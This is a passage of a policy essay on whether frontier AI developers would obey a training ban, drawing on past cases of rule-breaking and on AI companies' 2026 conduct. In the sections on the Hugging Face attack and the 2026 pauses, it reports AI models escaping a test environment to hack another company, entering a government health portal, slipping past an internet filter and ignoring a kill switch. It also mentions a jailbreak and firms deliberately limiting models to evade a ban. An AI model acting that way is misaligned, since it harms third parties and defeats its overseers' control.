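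*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the global rise in emissions to that region. The researchers used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which were close enough to detect individual plumes of polluted air. They ran weather models to work out where the plumes had come from, as they explained in Dialogue Earth. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Nature Asia. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

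In a 2018 investigation, described in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of insulating foam. These firms had lawful alternatives, but CFC-11 was cheaper and worked well. Unlike DuPont, they bought the chemical and earned nothing from the switch to a substitute.

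Chinese authorities inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise, and eastern China accounted for more than half of the drop. Scientists think enforcement was probably responsible. But related chemicals from the same region had started to decline a year or two earlier, so production may already have been falling when the first paper appeared in May 2018. Foam made with the illegal gas could leak for decades after production stops.

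Unlike CFC-11 production, frontier training leaves no telltale trace in the air. The nearest equivalent to air monitoring is a count of the world's AI chips. It could show that some chips were missing but not where they were, much as the stations in Hawaii and elsewhere showed that somebody was making CFC-11.

Scientists needed nearby stations to find the source, and most of the world does not have them. The Conversation (2019) called for more monitoring stations to find future violations faster. It would make sense to invest in monitoring for a training ban too, before anyone suspected a particular company, because an authority that began designing its meters only after chips went missing would probably not have them ready until the training run had finished.

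### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and insert it into bacteria, which would copy it. Some feared that the bacteria might spread dangerous genes, such as those from a virus that causes tumours. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists to halt certain experiments until somebody could assess the risks.

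The halt was only a request, but scientists seem to have obeyed it. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, found no known violation during this voluntary phase. The halt was also short. Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to agree on safety precautions, and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee adopted them as interim rules the day the meeting ended. The NIH issued full guidelines for research it funded in June 1976.

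Berg, who asked for the pause, had helped invent the technique and had a great deal to lose by stopping. Many of his colleagues shared his fears and knew that a scandal could lead Congress to impose much stricter rules. Few laboratories yet had the skills to do the experiments. The leading AI developers are also few and know each other well. But their chief executives have not jointly asked for a halt, and a seven-month pause to write rules is much easier to accept than a ban with no end date.

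### The race for the insulin gene

The guidelines came under more strain once the work had obvious commercial value. In early 1977, teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Harvard and the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles were among those racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. Patents on the basic gene-splicing technique later earned Stanford and UCSF more than $100 million, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute.

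To carry a gene into bacteria, scientists need a vector, usually a small ring of DNA. The best one available was pBR322, which researchers at UCSF had designed. Under the guidelines, an advisory committee could approve a vector, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it. The committee gave pBR322 provisional approval in mid-January, and the news reached UCSF by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently did not know that certification was a separate step, and he began to copy the insulin gene.

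Ullrich and his colleagues learned at a meeting on 4 February that the vector was not yet certified. They made no new copies of the gene after that, according to a later university report, but kept growing and examining the existing ones until at least 3 March. In the view of the federal judge who later examined the evidence, what began as a mistake had become a knowing breach.

William Rutter, who led the project with Howard Goodman, then spoke informally by telephone with the deputy director of the NIH. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, and nobody made a formal report. On 18 April the NIH certified a different vector, which was less effective and less safe. The team said it had repeated the work with this vector. It sent a paper to the journal Science on 9 May and announced its success at a press conference two weeks later.

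Rumours spread anyway, and the chairman of the university's safety committee heard about the breach through a technician in May, but his committee never learned enough to realise there had been a violation. The head of the NIH office responsible for the guidelines apparently found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for Science, telephoned him. Wade published the story on 30 September, about six months after Ullrich had destroyed the bacteria.

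Other scientists were also asking how the team had finished so quickly under strict rules when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments (The Harvard Crimson, 1977). An AI company's rivals could similarly notice if its small, legal model improved faster than its declared training could explain. They would have a strong motive to report it, and enough expertise to tell a clever new method from a suspicious one better than most inspectors could.

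The Senate held hearings, but the university and the NIH took no further action. By then pBR322 had been certified, and tests had shown it to be safer than the permitted alternatives, so the breach caused no known harm. Its timing still mattered, because Congress was considering laws on gene splicing that spring. Cook-Deegan thinks prompt disclosure might have led to tougher legislation, which gave both the scientists and the NIH a reason to avoid publicity.

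In 1995, the judge in a patent case found that the team had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiments and used data from them in its paper and patent application. Rutter and Goodman had sent each other registered letters in March 1977 saying that they were keeping the DNA. They testified that they had later destroyed it, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman's notes of a call that month to Genentech, a young biotechnology company, included the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Because of these findings, the judge refused to enforce the patent. An appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997 because, whatever the scientists had done, breaking the NIH's rules had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent.

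If the judge was right about the DNA, the team kept what it had learned from the bacteria even after giving them up. A court enforcing a training ban would have to search for engineers' notes and examples the model had written, as well as the weights.

Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist, openly criticized the NIH's gene-splicing guidelines and thought the dangers were imaginary. He came under investigation in late 1977 because a required agreement was missing from the NIH's files. The NIH suspended his gene-splicing grants for five months before investigators cleared him of breaking the guidelines. An authority that watched only the AI companies that complained about a ban might likewise punish a company that had complied.

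Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules deliberately. In July 1980 he gave an experimental gene treatment to two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, before his university had decided on his proposal. The university rejected it days later. He told the patients and foreign colleagues that he would not use recombinant DNA, and then used it. Rumours reached an NIH scientist, and the Los Angeles Times published the story that October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan considers the damage to Cline's reputation an appropriate penalty for a scientist who wanted recognition.

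Biologists depended on public grants and built their careers by publishing, so the NIH could threaten both their income and their standing. Neither threat would work as well on a frontier developer that pays for its own research and can keep the results secret. Competition and commercial interests were already changing biology, however. Yi (2025) describes how, by the late 1970s, criticism of how regulation and university patents affected scientific competition increasingly overshadowed worries about safety. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the NIH had made them heavier, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. Researchers who think a training threshold is arbitrary might likewise lose respect for it, even if they accepted a pause at first.

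### How the cases compare

The table lists the secret production of CFC-11 separately from the lawful phase-out by DuPont and the other large producers because the two had very different results. The last column is based on a ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

| | Truck engines, to 1998 | Volkswagen, to 2015 | Large CFC producers, from 1988 | Secret CFC-11, from about 2012 | UCSF gene work, 1977 | Frontier training under a ban |
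|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms or groups | Seven, with 95% of the US market | One | A small number | Unknown, with many small buyers | One laboratory, with a few rivals | A few leading developers |
| Visibility of inputs | Low: software inside the engine | Low: software inside the car | High: large chemical plants | Low at the factory, but the gas shows up in the air | Low: ordinary laboratory materials | High for big clusters, low for what declared chips are doing |
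| Lawful substitute | Engines that burned more fuel | Costlier controls, or no diesel cars | New chemicals they could sell at a profit | Foaming agents that cost more | A less effective vector | Smaller and existing models |
| Size of the gain from cheating | Better fuel economy in a competitive market | Entry into the US diesel market | Small | Modest savings on each batch of foam | Scientific fame and a valuable patent | Possibly tens of billions of dollars |
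| How it came to light | EPA test of one engine | Road tests by university researchers | No major breach known | Air measurements, then a campaign group's visits | Rumours and a journalist | Untested |
| Time hidden | About 9 years | About 7 years | Not applicable | About 5 years | About 6 months | Untested |
| Penalty | $83.4 million, in a settlement of over $1 billion | About $20 billion in the US, and prison | Not applicable | Closure of some plants | None from the NIH | Up to 20 years in prison and dissolution |

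The companies that complied most reliably could make money within the rules. DuPont profited from the ban by selling substitutes, while Volkswagen's engineers believed that a car that met the emissions limits would not sell. An AI company would probably fall between them, depending on how much it could earn from models below the threshold. Governments could make compliance more profitable, for example by buying services that run on permitted models or by letting companies keep selling existing ones. The Sanders-Casar pause would let companies keep selling models already on the market, but its ban on modifying them would make them less useful over time.

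The number of companies seems to matter less. Seven firms controlled the truck engine market, and all faced the same accusation. A few companies are easier to inspect than many, but only if inspectors can see the banned activity. The EPA knew every engine maker and approved every engine, but still missed the software for years. Inspectors who knew the address of every large data centre would have the same difficulty detecting a banned training run.

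An EPA test exposed the first truck engine, and independent measurements or gossip exposed the other breaches. Nobody uncovered the main violation in any of these cases by checking the violators' own reports. Self-reporting was the weakest part of every one of these systems, and an authority that relied on AI companies to declare their own training runs would repeat that weakness.

### The violations missing from these histories

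Famous scandals, like records of corporate fraud, are a biased sample because they leave out violations that stayed secret. Any average of how long such secrets last would also leave out a manufacturer that hid a defeat device for 20 years and then stopped selling the engine without being caught.

The bias also works in the other direction, since thousands of firms follow ordinary safety rules without anyone writing about them. The moratorium of 1974 and the big producers' withdrawal from CFCs are well known partly because they were unusual successes. So we cannot estimate from these histories what share of AI companies would comply. Even the moratorium's clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because no inspectors visited laboratories in 1974 to check for violations.

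CFC-11 is a partial exception. The stations measured the gas in the air whether or not anyone had caught its producers, so scientists could estimate total unreported production. They calculated that it had probably averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Chinese inspectors found far less, and nobody has identified where the rest of the global rise came from. Most of the violators may therefore have escaped punishment, even though the illegal production largely stopped.

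## How AI companies have behaved under laws and government orders

Frontier developers have a short record of responding to laws and government orders, and none of it involves a ban on training. Some of it concerns direct orders, which require a named company to do a particular thing immediately or by a deadline. The rest concerns general rules, which apply to a whole industry and leave each company to work out what it must do. A training ban could take either form. Congress might pass a rule that leaves developers to count their own computing operations, or an official might order a company to switch off a particular cluster.

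### The order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the company received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

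Anthropic did more than the order required by cutting off all users, including Americans. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By 10:29 that evening, the Associated Press was reporting that both models were offline, in a story published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic had taken about five hours to withdraw a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available.

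Anthropic complied but objected. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

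Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and smaller models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

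The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to actively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for tests.

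This is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will obey an abrupt and expensive order that it thinks is wrong. But Anthropic gave up less than it would under a training ban. It lost its two newest models for 19 days, hoped from the start to get them back soon, and did not have to stop any training or delete any weights.

Officials could also see almost immediately whether the company had obeyed, because anyone with an account could check whether Fable 5 still worked. The part of the order covering Anthropic's foreign employees was harder to check. Nobody has suggested that the company broke that part, but an outsider could not have known whether a foreign researcher in the office was still using Mythos 5. Most of what a training ban forbids would be similarly hidden from outsiders.

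### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic had already been in a dispute for months with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department began using Claude in March 2025 and later insisted on being allowed to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

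Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. In the first week of March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

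Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

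The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation in April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both courts could be right because the law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They also held that the department's failure to follow the required procedure before excluding the company had not affected the outcome.

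Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request.

Anthropic did not defy the law in any of this. A supplier may legally refuse a contract term, and the designations applied to the department and its contractors and did not order Anthropic to do anything. When the company lost, it asked for a rehearing. If it behaved the same way under a training ban, it would stop training and challenge the ban in court.

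The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept serious losses for something they believe in, which makes their behavior harder to predict from financial incentives alone. They might obey a ban that would be profitable to break, or resist one that they thought would help an authoritarian state.

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, so a developer would have less reason to obey a government's ban if it expected officials to punish it for its opinions. An independent agency with published procedures would probably deter developers more than a minister acting alone, even if both could impose the same penalties.

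### OpenAI and California's safety law

General rules have led to more disputes about what the law means. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, which no regulator had made.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when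 a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

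California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and as far as the public record shows, no court or regulator has ruled on the allegation. The case therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law, but it shows what can happen when a company writes a rule, interprets it and tests its own compliance. Critics could at least challenge OpenAI's interpretation, because the company published it in the safety report that accompanied the model. A developer that counted its own operations under a training ban would have similar freedom to decide which ones to leave out, and no product launch would draw critics' attention.

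### The Hugging Face attack

California acted more forcefully after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models in what should have been a closed environment. The models got out, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and at the end of September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a direct order to hand over information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, and told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

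Bonta sued on 16 November. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its tests better and spend more on safety. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

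The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, even though OpenAI had openly acknowledged what its models did. That is quick for a complicated case, but a state that took as long to sue over a 90-day training run would do so about a month after the run ended.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought something closer to a ban, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, as Tom's Hardware reports in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted it, OpenAI's response would be better evidence about a training ban than any other episode here, because the order would apply to development itself.

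Timing was also the problem when an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. Whether such a delay breaks the law depends on who had a duty to report and how soon. Australia's privacy law places the duty to report a data breach mainly on the organisation that holds the data, so a company whose software enters somebody else's system may have no clear deadline. SB 53, by contrast, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A training ban would need deadlines at least that clear for reporting a run that accidentally passed the limit.

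### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The data centre needed electricity sooner than the local grid could supply it, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 there were about 35 on the site, and none had an air-pollution permit. xAI and local officials held that temporary turbines did not need one during their first year.

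The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, disagreed. The city's mayor had said that only 15 were running, but in April 2025 the group published aerial thermal images in which 33 appeared to be giving off heat. In June it announced that it intended to sue xAI on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI said that its turbines complied with all applicable laws. In July the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them.

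In January 2026 the EPA issued new national standards for gas turbines and, according to press reports, rejected the argument that portable turbines like xAI's needed no permit. That undermines xAI's interpretation, but it is not a court ruling that the company broke the law in Memphis.

xAI hid very little, since anybody could see the turbines from the air. What it gained was time. It released Grok 3, a model it had trained at Colossus, in February 2025, five months before the county granted the permit. By the time regulators had worked out what the law required, the company had its model. A training ban would face the same problem if a developer could keep its chips running while officials considered whether its interpretation was right. It would be safer to require permission before the run starts, so that any delay works against the company instead of in its favour.

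The thermal images also give some real-world support to the research on finding data centres by their heat and power, because a campaign group with a hired aircraft could use them to contradict an official account of what was running at a known site.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

The clearest example of a quiet breach involves Anthropic, the company that switched off Fable 5 within hours. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online collections to build a permanent library and train its models. Three authors sued in August 2024, more than three years after the first downloads, and many of the details emerged from documents and testimony in the lawsuit.

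In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, and so was its scanning of books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not excuse keeping pirated copies in a central library, and ordered a trial on those copies and the damages. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but had preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

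Anthropic settled that September, before the trial. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It admitted no wrongdoing and said the deal resolved the authors' remaining "legacy" claims. The case ended without a verdict, but the judge's ruling makes it better supported than the allegations against OpenAI.

The payment was a record for a US copyright case, but it was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic that month. In the terms of the deterrence model, it was a fine that the company could easily afford. Anthropic forfeited the copies but kept the models it had trained, because the judge had found the training itself lawful. The company had faced a much larger danger, however. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately copied work, which would have come to $72 billion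 for 480,000 books. A jury might never have awarded anything close to that, but the possibility probably helped to persuade the company to settle.

### The first months of the EU AI Act

As far as the public record shows, the European Commission had not fined any provider of general-purpose models under the AI Act by early December 2026. It had held that power for only four months, which is a short time for an investigation of this kind. Models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence about whether companies are obeying the Act.

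The companies' earlier response to the Act is more informative. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers could follow to show they were complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing to sign was legal, and Meta still has to obey the Act. But companies disagreed openly with the regulator over a code that required fairly modest paperwork, so they would probably dispute every definition in a ban.

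### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 without being ordered to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the part of training that rewards a model for solving problems) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It announced this on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

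On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Tom's Hardware adds that an agent had ignored a "kill switch", which suggests that stopping an agent may be harder than ending a training job.

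Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November, Amodei disclosed a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run.

These episodes are good evidence that a developer can stop large training runs quickly and restart them later. A company would therefore struggle to persuade a judge that a temporary shutdown would ruin it. Both companies were still leading the industry afterwards, which also undermines any claim that competition makes even a short halt impossible.

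They are much weaker evidence about a government-imposed pause. OpenAI decided which training to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could not tell how much of the rest continued under labels such as "most capable models". Its agents were breaking into other people's computers, so it had its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits. A ban would apply even when a company believed its next model was safe, and it could last for years.

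OpenAI's judgement about when to restart may not have been reliable either. The September incident occurred 23 days after the company resumed its largest run. The incident may have involved a different run, but OpenAI evidently still lacked safeguards it needed. Under a ban, a regulator would decide when training could restart.

### Specific orders and general duties

The table compares the main episodes by how easily an outsider could have checked whether the company was complying.

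| Episode | What the company had to do | Could outsiders check? | What the company did | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Suspend foreigners' access to two models at once | Yes for customers, not easily for staff | Cut off all users within about five hours | Order withdrawn on 30 June |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Follow its own safety framework | Partly, from published reports | Relied on a narrow reading of the framework | Allegation, with no known ruling |
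| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Avoid unfair practices and public nuisance | Only after the attack | Acknowledged the attack and promised better safeguards | Lawsuit pending |
| xAI, Memphis turbines | Obtain air permits, unless exempt | Yes, from the air | Ran the turbines while claiming an exemption | Permit granted for 15 in 2025; the EPA later rejected the exemption |
| Anthropic, pirated books | Respect copyright | No, until the lawsuit | Downloaded and kept the files | Settled for $1.5 billion |

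The record tentatively suggests that a company obeyed at once when the government named the product, set a deadline and could see whether the company had complied. When companies had to interpret a general duty and enforcement was slow or uncertain, they tended to choose the reading that let them continue. Anthropic did both, so differences in character between companies cannot explain all of the pattern. But Anthropic had also changed, from a tiny start-up when it downloaded the books to a large company with many lawyers when it received the export order.

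Visibility alone doesn't seem to be enough to deter a company. xAI's turbines were easy to see, but the county did not order the company to turn them off, and its officials accepted the exemption. A regulator would therefore do well to turn a training ban into specific instructions, such as to disconnect the fast links between certain groups of chips by noon on Friday and let an inspector confirm it. A company could still cheat elsewhere, but to keep using those links it would have to disobey an order it could not claim to have misunderstood.

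This evidence comes from very few cases. The US government has ordered a frontier developer to withdraw a model only once, in the June suspension, and the developer complied. Even if companies would obey only half of such orders, there would be a 50% chance of seeing this record. It would take 29 orders in a row, all obeyed, to be 95% confident that companies obey at least nine in ten. The cases under general rules are also a poor sample, because they are the ones that attracted attention.

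As with the older bans, the record would not include any breach that a company successfully concealed. Every breach or alleged breach described here became known through a lawsuit, an aerial photograph, a public release or an attack on somebody else's computers. The pirated library took more than three years to reach court even though millions of authors and publishers had an interest in finding it, and a secret training run would have no such victims to look for it.

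## Lawful ways round a ban, and moving abroad

A training ban would leave some room for interpretation, like the general rules that AI companies have read in their own favour. A company that could lawfully get most of what it wanted would have little reason to risk dissolution for the rest. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay by a corporate lawyer on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. The lawyer compares such bans to tax law. Multinationals arrange their affairs right up to the line between avoidance and evasion, and keep audited books to prove they stayed within the law. The lawyer guesses that they get away with "maybe 80%", and argues that this much avoidance would be unacceptable under an AGI ban.

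### How loopholes change the temptation to cheat

The deterrence model can include this option. Let v be the share of the gain, G, that the company can get lawfully. If a company caught cheating forfeits the model and pays F, secret training is worth G − p(G + F) on average, while lawful avoidance is worth vG for certain. The company therefore prefers avoidance when

p ≥ (1 − v)G / (G + F)

In the earlier worked example, with $70 billion to gain and a $2.1 billion fine, the ban deterred cheating only if the chance of detection reached 97%. That assumed the company could get none of the gain lawfully. If it could get 80% lawfully, a 19% chance of detection would be enough. The lawyer's 80% is an impression of how tax works and may be far too high for AI, but any sizeable loophole would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

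A ban with loopholes would therefore lead to fewer secret violations but achieve much less of its purpose. Closing the loopholes would make cheating more tempting. If legislators reduced v from 80% to 20%, the required chance of detection would rise from 19% to 78%, so they would need to improve inspections at the same time.

### Getting more from a permitted run

A company could simply stop just short of the limit, since a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations is almost as useful as one of 10^25. It would then try to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If T₀ is the original threshold, t the number of months since then and h the halving time, the threshold that holds capabilities steady is

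T₀ × 2^(−t/h)

After two years, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^24. If officials adjusted it only once a year, the best lawful run would become nearly three times as effective between adjustments. Epoch's range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the yearly improvement could be a factor of 1.8 to 5. Progress might slow under a ban, because researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest runs.

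Companies can also make a system more capable without training it further. They can let a finished model work longer on each problem, connect it to other software, or have several copies check each other's answers. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would bar companies from modifying a covered model, but it is unclear whether adding new software around an unchanged model would count as a modification.

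Better counting rules would help with some of this. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, for example, count the computation used to generate artificial training data. Counting all inference would be much harder to justify, because a popular chatbot could pass 10^25 operations just by answering questions.

### Arguing about what counts as superintelligence

A capability ban would leave more room for legal dispute. On 3 September 2026, Sanders announced his bill and OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested Astra could qualify as AGI. Under a ban, OpenAI would have a strong incentive to emphasise what its model could not do.

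Stan reports that the bill would ban systems that beat human performance in most "domains or tasks". If officials tested a model on 100 tasks, it could lawfully beat people at no more than 50 of them. The company would therefore dispute which tasks were on the list, and might deliberately leave its model bad at a few of them.

The LessWrong essay is mainly about a different weakness. Some proposals define the banned AI as any that could lead to human extinction, and the lawyer objects that such a law could not take effect until it was too late. That overstates the problem, because a prosecutor could in principle prove that a model had a dangerous ability before anyone used it. In practice, this would be hard to prove. The Sanders-Casar bill has the same difficulty in its second test, which covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity.

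The essay instead recommends banning specific warning signs, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. Companies would face strict liability, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. The proposal is based on nuclear arms control, where inspectors work with fixed quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

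The nuclear comparison seems to support compute thresholds at least as much as limits on a model's abilities, though the essay dismisses thresholds as a crude substitute that companies would learn to get around. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count chips, but they have no comparable way to measure deception. Strict liability is more promising, because a developer that would be punished even for an honest mistake about its model's abilities would probably stay well within the legal limit.

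### How Nvidia designed chips to fit export limits

Nvidia's sales to China show how quickly a company can adapt to a numerical limit. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The performance score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handled.

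Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. Within about a month the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023.

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed from 2022 |
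| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |

Chinese developers still trained large models despite the slower connections. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, partly by writing software to work round the slow links. That run used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations or a little more, about three times the treaty draft's limit.

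In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for data exchange and added one for performance relative to the chip's size. For a chip as large as an H100, restrictions now began at a score of 2,400. By November, reports described a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20, with a score of 2,368. A month-long training run of 10^25 operations would take about 67,000 H20s, compared with 10,000 H100s. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it good at inference.

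Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that December that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell, so a company that designs a product to fall just within a rule risks losing money if the rule is tightened.

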